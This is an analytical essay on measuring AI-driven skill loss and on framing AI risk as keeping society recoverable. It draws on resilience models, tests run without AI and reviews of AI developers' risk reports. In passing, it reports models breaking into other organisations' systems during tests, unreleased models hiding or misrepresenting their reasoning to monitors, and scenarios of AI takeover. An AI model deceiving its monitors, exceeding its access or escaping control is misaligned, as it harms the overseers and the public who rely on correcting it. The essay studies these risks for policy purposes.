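| Long, frequent record | Rarely | Yes for websites, no for knowledge itself | No |
| Slow pressure | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Right kind of threshold | Possible but not shown | Possible if people cut their effort sharply | Unknown |

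A hospital that uses AI for every procedure stops producing data on what its doctors can do alone. The Polish colonoscopy clinics had such data only because they left the AI off on some days.

For shared knowledge, websites such as Stack Overflow have years of daily records, but these show only what people publish.

Whether people or AI make the decisions is even harder to track. A hospital's files may show that a doctor approved every diagnosis, even if the doctors accept whatever the AI suggests. The largest records come from AI companies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an index that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built from over four million conversations. It classes about 57% of use as augmentation, in which people work with the AI, and 43% as automation, in which they hand the task over. These labels are only a rough guide to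 how much of the thinking people still do, and the index covers only one company's products.

The pressure may also rise in jumps. Park and colleagues estimate that AI capability relative to human experts rose from 0.57 with GPT-3.5 to 0.86 with GPT-4, one model generation later. If people's reliance on AI jumps similarly, their skills have no time to settle at intermediate levels, and no trend can form.

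### How rising performance can hide a loss

People's output on familiar tasks can rise while their ability to work without AI falls. This effect, called masking, makes ordinary performance figures misleading.

Battu explains it by separating routine work from the ability to change methods. In his model, the chance of moving to a better method is roughly proportional to exp(−c/z), where z is adaptive capacity and c increases with the difference between the old and new methods. Raising AI assistance from 0 to 0.5 lowers capacity by about a quarter, from 0.954 to 0.713. With invented values of c, this reduces the chance of moving to a similar method (c = 1) by 30% and to a very different one (c = 5) by 83%. Routine work requires no such move, so measures of routine performance could stay the same or improve.

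Fan reports a real example from an online learning platform with records of 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them. Their results on unsupervised work improved, but they remembered less when tested under supervision. A school that looked only at the unsupervised work would have concluded that its students were learning more.

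Masking can be strongest where the AI is best. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates organisations whose staff look for errors with an automated checker. With the weakest checker, an organisation finds 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the best one, it finds 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because its staff no longer do any routine practice. The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, since practice is not worthwhile for them while the checker is so good. The loss is reversible. Staff start retraining as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods the gap between the two organisations has narrowed to 6 percentage points.

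The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* found a small effect of the same kind. People's scores with AI overestimated their later unaided scores by an average of 0.22 correct items per minute. People who had not asked for AI scored an average of 0.15 higher later than they had earlier.

To detect skill loss that AI masks, an organisation would have to measure how well its people handle unfamiliar problems without AI. Battu also suggests timing how long they take to diagnose a new kind of failure, and how quickly their performance recovers after they lose the AI. The organisation would also have to test the right skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes research on airline pilots in which automation left manual control largely intact but weakened awareness of the situation, diagnosis of failures and decisions about what to do next. An airline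 that tested only manual flying might miss most of the loss.

### Watching skill for slower recovery

Park and colleagues suggest monitoring measures of skill for critical slowing down and rising variance, which could give advance warning of a collapse. But these signals are unreliable in their own model.

When people are near full capability and delegate almost nothing to the AI, a small rise in delegation dies away at the rate γ(1 − K), where K is the AI's capability and γ is how strongly people respond to the difference between its capability and their own. This rate reaches zero only at K = 1. In the simulations, chance fluctuations tip people into dependence at values of K well below 1, and people's average final capability is already down to 0.045 at K = 0.95. An analyst who extrapolated the falling rate to zero would therefore expect the collapse too late, at K = 1.

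The return rate would also fall only modestly as capability collapsed. Between K = 0.80 and K = 0.85, it falls by a quarter, from 0.20γ to 0.15γ, while average final capability drops from above 0.80 to 0.59. Some slowing does come before the collapse, so the signal has some value, but it would not show how close the collapse was.

Skill may also be the wrong variable to watch. In the same equations, if skill falls slightly and delegation doesn't change, skill recovers at about the learning rate, α, however capable the AI is. Recovery slows first in delegation, and the slowing appears in skill data only indirectly, as people who delegate more become less skilled.

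The available records are far too short to detect such a transition. Park and colleagues use average mathematics scores from seven tests between 2003 and 2022. Detecting a modest slowdown in Battu's model takes about 155 measurements at each level of pressure, which would take about 465 years per level at one test every three years.

### Testing people without AI

A planned trial without AI measures people's ability directly, so nobody has to infer its stability from fluctuations. Gan and Gan propose planting known errors among correct cases. The testers count both the errors that staff find and the correct cases they wrongly flag, because someone who flagged everything would find every error. One score combines the two:

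d′ = z(share of errors found) − z(share of correct cases wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. Staff who find half the errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct cases therefore score 1.645.

Small trials can miss a real decline. With 100 errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of this score is about 0.25. Suppose the staff lose 15% of their trained ability, as they would after one period without practice or training in Gan and Gan's example. Their score falls by only about 0.12, and they find about 45% of errors instead of 50%. To detect this loss, testers would need more cases, a longer interval between tests, or results from many people. Fan estimates that a study of how students' use of AI affects their unaided ability would need thousands of participants.

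Testers also need a comparison group that works without AI throughout. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses a study that tested people on new items just after they had used AI and found that their accuracy fell from week to week. The study had no such comparison group, so the researchers could not tell whether AI had caused the decline.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that losing an existing skill is the most visible kind of harm, because earlier assessments show that the person once had it. A doctor who trained with AI from the start has no such earlier result. A hospital that tested only its older staff could therefore find no decline even if newer doctors had never acquired the skill. To detect this, it would have to compare new doctors with earlier cohorts at the same stage of training, or with colleagues who trained without AI.

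Regulators already require similar tests in some professions. American nuclear reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

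The same method could reveal whether people still control decisions. An organisation could plant wrong recommendations among the AI's real ones, with safeguards to stop anyone acting on them, and count how many its staff reject. Park and colleagues cite a study in which 42% of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. If that share rose each year at a hospital, its doctors' approval would be turning into a formality, even if they still signed every file.

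A one-day trial shows what people can do that day, but not whether they would regain a lost skill after weeks or months without AI. Staff who know about the trial may also prepare for it or try harder than usual. Occasional trials also do little to preserve skill. In the simulations by Park and colleagues with K = 0.9, final capability rose from 0.127 to only 0.16 when the AI was unavailable 5% of the time, and to 0.346 when it was unavailable 25% of the time.

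### Surveys, incident reports and composite indicators

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can show how quickly people come to rely on AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that the share using AI for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. The paper interprets participants' falling confidence as a sign that their skills were eroding.

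But people can be wrong about their own skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 27% of participants said they had become better at detecting false news even though their measured performance had declined. Surveys are therefore more useful for tracking pressure on a society than for finding out whether its skills have survived.

Incident reports only record failures that somebody noticed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which it discovered only in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The number of reports can therefore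 rise because of better searches as well as more failures. A profession that slowly loses a skill may produce no reports until the AI fails.

Governments could instead combine many indicators. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm, such as poor health or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the means of responding and recovering immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stockpiled medicines. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more cybersecurity staff. For each group, an assessor chooses easily measured proxies for things that are harder to measure.

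The prototype covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, and the researchers tried it on Australia. They found that the country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6, and that only 15% of government bodies met required cybersecurity practices in 2024. They used the 1.8 million Australian developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a stand-in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, though most of those developers probably work on other things. They gave Australia no overall score and could not judge whether its resilience was adequate, because they lacked a baseline and comparable figures from other countries.

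Nobody has yet checked whether countries that score well on the framework suffer less from AI-related shocks. Gandhi and colleagues call it a preliminary input to risk assessment and leave deskilling, chronic over-reliance and loss of control over AI to future work. The framework also describes a single point in time, so the assessment would have to be repeated to show a trend. Coping capacity includes both absorbing a shock and recovering from it, so a high score could not show whether a country had ecological resilience, engineering resilience or both. The framework may help a government find gaps in its defences against attacks, but it was not built to detect a regime shift.

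### Testing the AI models themselves

Developers and outside evaluators also test AI models for danger. This is separate from detecting change in society, since testing a model can't show whether a hospital's doctors could work without that model.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July 2026. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its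 methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The doubt about the methods matters because a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance that the risk is high is 10% before the assessment. The assessment reports a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 80% of the time when it is high. A report of low risk then reduces that chance only to about 8.6%.

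The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR had much more access for a second review, on AI that automates research and development. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Anthropic chose this level of capability as a trigger for concern, so it is neither a basin boundary nor a level at which a regime disappears. The disagreement shows that a developer and an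 outside evaluator can differ over whether the same models have crossed a threshold set in advance.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests in particular. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge it.

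### Would a warning leave enough time?

A warning is useful only if collecting the data and responding take less time than remains before the threshold. In an invented example, a health service's doctors now detect 80% of cases of a disease without AI, and this share falls by 2 percentage points a year. Below 60%, too few skilled doctors remain to teach the next generation, so 60% is the threshold, or basin boundary, and it is ten years away. The service needs three years to agree on and fund a training programme, and four more before the newly trained doctors make a difference. That leaves less than three years to collect the data.

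| Method | Years of data | Years to respond | Total | Years until the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly test with 400 cases of the disease | 4 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Yearly test with 1,600 cases of the disease | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Monthly tests for slower recovery | about 7 | 7 | about 14 | 10 |

With 400 cases, each yearly result has a standard error of about 2 points, so the service needs five tests over four years to have a good chance of detecting the decline. With 1,600 cases, the error halves to about 1 point, and three tests over two years are enough. The last row assumes 40 monthly measurements at each of two levels of pressure. In Battu's model, that many measurements were enough only when the pressure was close to the level at which the regime disappears.

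The service could also decide in advance when to act. Skill falls another 14 points during the seven-year response, so the service has to start responding while detection is still at 74% or higher. Gan and Gan make the same calculation for an organisation that loses 10% of its capability each period and must wait four periods for new training to help. To keep its capability at or above a required level of 1 until then, the organisation must start with about 1.37.

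If detection fell by 4 points a year instead, the boundary would be five years away, but the response would still take seven. Even a perfect test could not give enough warning, so the service would have to start training doctors before it had evidence of a decline. The same applies if a new model or a sudden wave of layoffs causes a shift within months, because nobody is likely to detect it in time. It is also not yet possible to predict where the threshold lies.

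Slower changes leave more time for detection. Ordinary records can show that people are publishing less of what they know, as they already have for Stack Overflow. They could also show a formal transfer of decisions to AI if organisations logged who or what made each one. Only deliberate tests will show whether people could still solve the problems themselves or would reject a bad recommendation. Organisations would have to begin those tests while they still have enough people who trained without AI to provide a baseline.

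## Should AI risk be framed as keeping society recoverable?

Keeping society recoverable is a good aim when AI causes harm gradually, because people can still act while the harm builds up. The aim is less useful for a sudden AI takeover, which might leave nobody able to act. In both cases, it means little until someone defines what would count as recovery.

Recoverability is already part of the usual definition of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), covers the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". His examples, given in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), include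 a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship.

Under both definitions, a war that killed half of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt what they had lost, but a bloodless coup could be one if it installed a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

These definitions only identify the worst outcomes. A stronger proposal makes the ability to correct course the main aim of AI policy. Governments usually respond to harm by investigating it, punishing whoever caused it and ordering repairs. That approach fails when the harm can't be repaired, so supporters want governments to act before harm becomes irreversible.

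### Limits on irreversible decisions

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, offer a formal version of this proposal. They doubt that anyone can prove an advanced AI system will always decide correctly, so they want to make sure no system can cause an irreversible loss by itself. Nuclear command systems and aviation procedures already follow this principle.

Shu and Wei propose three limits on AI systems. A system must not carry out an irreversible decision, such as using a weapon or shutting down a power grid, without human authorisation. It must not directly control critical resources such as energy systems or large computing clusters. And it must not expand its own permissions or abilities faster than a fixed rate without outside approval.

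A low error rate doesn't make such limits unnecessary. If each of N independent actions has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, this chance is about 1% for 10,000 actions and 63% for a million. The risk would stay level if engineers reduced p as fast as N grew, but Shu and Wei assume that p never falls below some minimum. The formula also requires errors to be independent. If thousands of copies of a model share a flaw, at least one loss is less likely than the formula implies, but many losses may happen at once.

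Control can also pass to an AI without anyone deciding to hand it over. Shu and Wei score each decision-maker by multiplying the number of its decisions, their average impact, how widely they spread and the share that takes effect without a real chance of reversal. Suppose a hospital's director makes five decisions a day with an impact of 100 each, all of them final, for a score of 500. An AI makes 2,000 decisions a day with an impact of 1 each, and no decision spreads beyond one case. If doctors properly review 90% of the AI's decisions, it scores 200. If busier doctors review only half, it scores 1,000 and becomes the hospital's main decision-maker, even though its software hasn't changed. There is no agreed scale for impact, and Shu and Wei accept that researchers still have to calibrate the model for each sector.

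Shu and Wei present a theorem that the three limits keep control with people, but their proof is a sketch with gaps. The third limit restricts how fast an AI's authority may grow but not how large it may become, so small permitted gains could add up over the years. More seriously, the first limit treats irreversibility as a property of single decisions. A hospital can easily reverse one day's decision to let an AI diagnose its patients, but after ten years of such decisions its doctors may have lost the skill, even though no single decision was irreversible.

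Shu and Wei describe this kind of drift in organisations that automate recommendations, then low-risk actions, then exceptions. Each step brings a visible gain, but meanwhile the organisations cut staff and let their old procedures decay. To catch such drift, a government would have to ask both whether it could reverse each decision and whether society can still recover from its present state.

### From which states can a society still recover?

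Viability theory is a branch of mathematics that studies whether a system can stay within chosen limits. *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) applied it to a lake surrounded by farms. The analyst first chooses which conditions are acceptable, lists the available actions and sets a time limit. The analyst then finds every state from which some series of actions would keep conditions acceptable until then. These states form the viability kernel. For any other state, the analyst asks whether some series of actions could restore acceptable conditions in time, and at what cost.

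In Martin's model, the amount of phosphorus in the water, P, changes according to

dP/dt = L − bP + P⁸/(1 + P⁸)

Here L is the phosphorus farms add, b is the rate at which the lake loses it, and the last term is the phosphorus the mud releases back into the water. The lake is clear enough when P is at most 0.5, and the farms make a profit when L is at least 0.1. Managers can raise or lower L by no more than 0.1 per time unit, because farmers need time to change their methods.

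Suppose P is 0.45, L is 0.6 and b is 0.8. The starting state is acceptable because the water is clear and the farms are profitable. But it lies outside the viability kernel, because even if managers immediately start cutting L as fast as they can, P passes 0.5 after about 0.2 time units, peaks at 0.59 and falls back below 0.5 only after 3. The cost of restoration is about 2.8 time units of murky water. In a lake with b = 0.4, the same starting state leads to murky water that never clears as long as the farms must stay profitable, so the cost of restoration is infinite.

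Martin defines "resilience" as the inverse of this cost for the worst disturbance that people expect. This measure differs from engineering and ecological resilience, which describe what a system does under fixed conditions, because it also depends on what people can do. Battu's model shows the difference. Suppose a region's hospitals need an adaptive capacity of at least 0.6 to deal with unfamiliar diseases. They use AI at an intensity of 0.5 and could cut this to 0.3, but any further cut would force them to turn patients away. The table shows how long they need to get back to 0.6 after a sudden loss of capacity.

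| Capacity after the loss | Time to recover if AI use stays at 0.5 | Time to recover if AI use falls to 0.3 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.30 | 12 | 2.3 |
| 0.213 | Never | 4.3 |
| 0.15 | Never | 12 |
| 0.14 | Never | Never |

At a capacity of 0.30, the hospitals are still inside the basin of attraction and would recover unaided, but too slowly if the region needs them back at full strength within 10 time units. To meet that deadline, they have to cut their AI use. At 0.213 they are outside the basin, so an analyst who measured only ecological resilience would expect a collapse, but they can still recover within 4.3 time units by acting at once. They lose this option if they wait longer than about 3.1 time units. The return rate at an AI intensity of 0.5 is 0.67 in all five rows, so measuring engineering resilience wouldn't distinguish the cases.

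A government can therefore make a society more recoverable by giving people more ways to act, even if it leaves the basin unchanged. Retired doctors willing to teach would help, as would spare staff in a neighbouring region.

But nobody has an equation for a real society as reliable as the one for the lake, and it is often unclear which actions are feasible. A health minister may have the legal power to withdraw an AI system from every hospital but lose office for trying. An analyst who counted that power as a feasible action would overestimate how recoverable the country is.

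### Gradual erosion and sudden takeover

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive pathway, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster. The system might pursue a harmless-sounding goal and gather computing power to achieve it. Each gain would help the system gather more and make it harder for people to intervene.

On the accumulative pathway, many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and people can no longer tell genuine news from fabrications. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments struggle to organise a joint response while dealing with crises at home.

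Bales describes a similar process, in which harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment make one another worse. He assumes that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it and that no single actor dominates the world. He aims to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

An obvious objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. These connections explain how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic reached almost every country, and most economies recovered. To show that a collapse would be unrecoverable, Kasirzadeh would also need to identify a feedback that prevents rebuilding, such as skills being lost because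 nobody is left to teach them.

Recoverability suits the accumulative pathway because people can still act at every stage before the final shock. Backup power, public trust and doctors who can work without AI leave a society with more options later. Kasirzadeh recommends that separate bodies monitor each sector and share what they find, so that someone notices when problems in several sectors add up.

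A takeover is different because it removes people's power to act. In viability theory's terms, the set of available actions is empty, so every unacceptable state is permanent unless the AI changes it. The only way to keep society recoverable would be to avoid creating an AI that nobody can stop, which is prevention. For this pathway, Kasirzadeh recommends international control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear arms control.

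### How seriously do experts take a sudden takeover?

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports on the Hinton Lectures he gave in Toronto that November. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that nobody who wanted to stop them could. He found it hard to put a number on the risk of a takeover, but called it "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible.

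He also put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If both figures assume equally fast development, they imply a risk of about 25% in each of the two years after that. He had already warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" when he joined the board (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). These are one expert's judgements, but he has long experience of the problem.

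Some laboratory staff are also alarmed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

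Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, the sources have information about unreleased models that outsiders lack. If they are right, METR's judgement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk in July is less reassuring, because it rested mainly on the models' limited abilities. Their account also weakens Shu and Wei's proposal, since limits on an AI's authority protect people only if the AI can't get around them.

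In their replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that the problem exists. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow enough for institutions to respond. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that AI might not be so dangerous, and Alexander (2026) responds to him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. A sceptic can therefore agree about where AI is heading but doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon.

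If AI develops slowly, gradual erosion may be the larger danger, and recoverability would be a good guide to most AI policy. But even a tenth of Christiano's three-year estimate would be a 5% chance of an irreversible loss. A government doesn't have to agree with him to think prevention deserves a lot of money and attention.

### How prevention, response and recovery combine

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and what they call resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

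p = c · g · e

where c is the chance of a catastrophe, g is the chance that it becomes global if it happens, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. The same multiplication works for any permanent loss if e is the chance that a global catastrophe becomes permanent. The table compares two invented risks.

| | AI takeover | AI-assisted attack on power grids |
|---|---|---|
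| Chance of a catastrophe (c) | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that it becomes global (g) | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that it is then permanent (e) | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of permanent loss | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| The same, with c halved | 4.05% | 0.4% |
| The same, with g lower by 10 percentage points | 7.2% | 0.4% |

Halving any one of the three factors halves the result. A better response that lowers g by 10 percentage points halves the danger from the power-grid attack but cuts the danger from a takeover by only a ninth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times each factor can be halved, and note that halving a probability close to 100% may be very hard. This favours prevention for a takeover, where g is 90%.

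A government with a large enough budget usually still does the most good by funding all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to each layer come first and later ones cost more. Recovery is especially difficult if an AI is trying to reach every survivor, because it could anticipate their plans. A refuge that would protect people from a pandemic might be of little use against such an AI.

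Some events weaken several layers of defence at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a regional war, which might never become global but could stop countries from cooperating against other dangers. A gradual loss of skill and trust could do the same if it left too few experts to check a new AI system, respond when it failed, or rebuild afterwards. Work against gradual erosion can therefore also make a sudden disaster less likely.

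### Objections to the aim

A society can recover from a disaster that kills millions of its people, so a government that cared only about recoverability would have no reason to prefer a mild recoverable disaster to one that deadly. Martin's approach partly addresses this objection by giving each recoverable outcome a cost. But Martin measures only how long the water stays murky and how much the farmers lose, so a government would have to add deaths and suffering. Recoverability works better as a constraint on policy than as its only goal.

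Confidence in recovery may also encourage people to take risks. Suppose new refuges and stockpiles reduce e from 10% to 5%, but developers respond by taking more risks, so c rises from 10% to 15%. If g is 50%, the chance of permanent loss falls from 0.5% to about 0.4%, while the chance of a global catastrophe rises from 5% to 7.5%. The policy would succeed by the standard of recoverability even though many more people could expect to suffer. The real effect on developers might be much smaller, and a regulator can limit this effect by holding developers to the same safety rules as if no refuges existed.

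A harder problem is that a society may not discover that it can't recover until it tries and fails. Few records could reveal an approaching threshold, and nobody can calculate a viability kernel for a country. But a government doesn't need to know exactly where the threshold lies if it stays close to states from which people have recovered. A hospital that has just worked for a month without its diagnostic AI knows that it could survive a month-long outage. It would have to repeat the exercise as staff changed, and the exercise would reveal little about whether it could survive a longer outage.

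Nobody can rehearse a takeover or the collapse of a whole country in this way. Martin's rule is to judge each state by the worst disturbance people expect, which again favours prevention here. A strict version could forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a disaster that starts with a useful invention. A government would still have to decide which disasters are plausible enough to count.

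Keeping society recoverable means keeping acceptable conditions within reach. That doesn't require every change to be reversible, and a permanent change can help. Few people would want to bring smallpox back, and a hospital shouldn't reject an AI that finds more cancers just because its doctors could never return to their old way of working. Shu and Wei would likewise allow irreversible decisions as long as people authorise them.

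Caution can still do harm. If a regulator delays a useful medical system for two years to make sure hospitals could manage without it, some patients may die who would have lived. A general preference for reversible choices isn't enough to decide whether the delay is worthwhile, because that depends on how many lives the system would save each year and how likely hospitals are to lose something they can't rebuild.

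### Recover to what, and for whom?

Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) point out in *From Metaphor to Measurement* that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient. They ask researchers to specify which state of a system they want to be resilient, to which disturbances and over what period. To clear a lake that is already murky, its managers have to break down the resilience of the murky state.

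AI could increase both the engineering resilience and the ecological resilience of an oppressive regime. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which a government watches its citizens, they resist, and it responds by watching them more closely. People who think they are being watched also censor themselves. The authorities could end small protests sooner, which would raise the regime's engineering resilience. They could also raise its ecological resilience by identifying organisers before a movement grew, because only a much larger shock would then bring the government down.

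Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems did those jobs, opponents would lose one of their main ways of removing a government. This could lead to the permanent dictatorship in Ord's list, either gradually or through a sudden seizure of power.

A promise only to restore order after a shock would not protect against this outcome. The same backup systems and emergency powers that help a democracy recover from a cyberattack could help a dictatorship recover from an uprising. Citizens and legislators therefore have to decide before a crisis which institutions an emergency plan must restore and when emergency powers must end.

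One group's recovery can also harm another group. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of early farmers with iron axes, who could clear more forest and grow more food. Eventually they cleared so much that leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil, and the earlier generations' security left later ones worse off. A health service could cause similar harm if it used AI to treat today's patients faster and stopped training the doctors that future patients might need. Regions can shift burdens too, as when one survives a drought only because the rest of the country sends supplies.

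In Martin's lake example, what counts as recoverable depends on which conditions are considered acceptable. If the farmers may never lose money, managers can't reduce phosphorus inputs (L) below 0.1, and some murky lakes with b = 0.4 will never clear. If the farmers accept losses for a while, managers can cut phosphorus further and save some of those lakes, even though the lakes' chemistry is the same. Martin leaves out the costs to the institution managing the lake. In a real dispute, someone would have to decide whether those costs matter and whether taxpayers should compensate the farmers.

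Sometimes no action can satisfy everyone. Suppose b is 0.4, the farmers still need L to be at least 0.1, and swimmers want P to stay below 0.2. With L at 0.1, P rises to about 0.25 even if the lake starts clean, so the viability kernel is empty. Either the farmers or the swimmers would have to accept less, or the farmers would need a way to make a profit with L below 0.08.

That last solution requires transformability, the capacity to create a new regime, as the Zimbabwean ranchers did when they replaced cattle with wildlife. A country might need it if AI did so much of the work that wages could no longer support most people. Restoring the old labour market might then be impossible, but the country could still become acceptable again by sharing income another way. A recovery plan aimed only at restoring the old jobs would leave out this option.

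The choice of acceptable conditions is fair only if the people who would live with the result have a say in it. A vote would help, but a majority might accept conditions intolerable for a minority, and people not yet born can't vote. Martin also expects people to want different things from the lake in later years. The acceptable conditions should therefore include people's power to revise them, through institutions such as free elections and independent courts. A government that met every other condition but abolished those institutions would leave later generations with no peaceful way to correct its mistakes.
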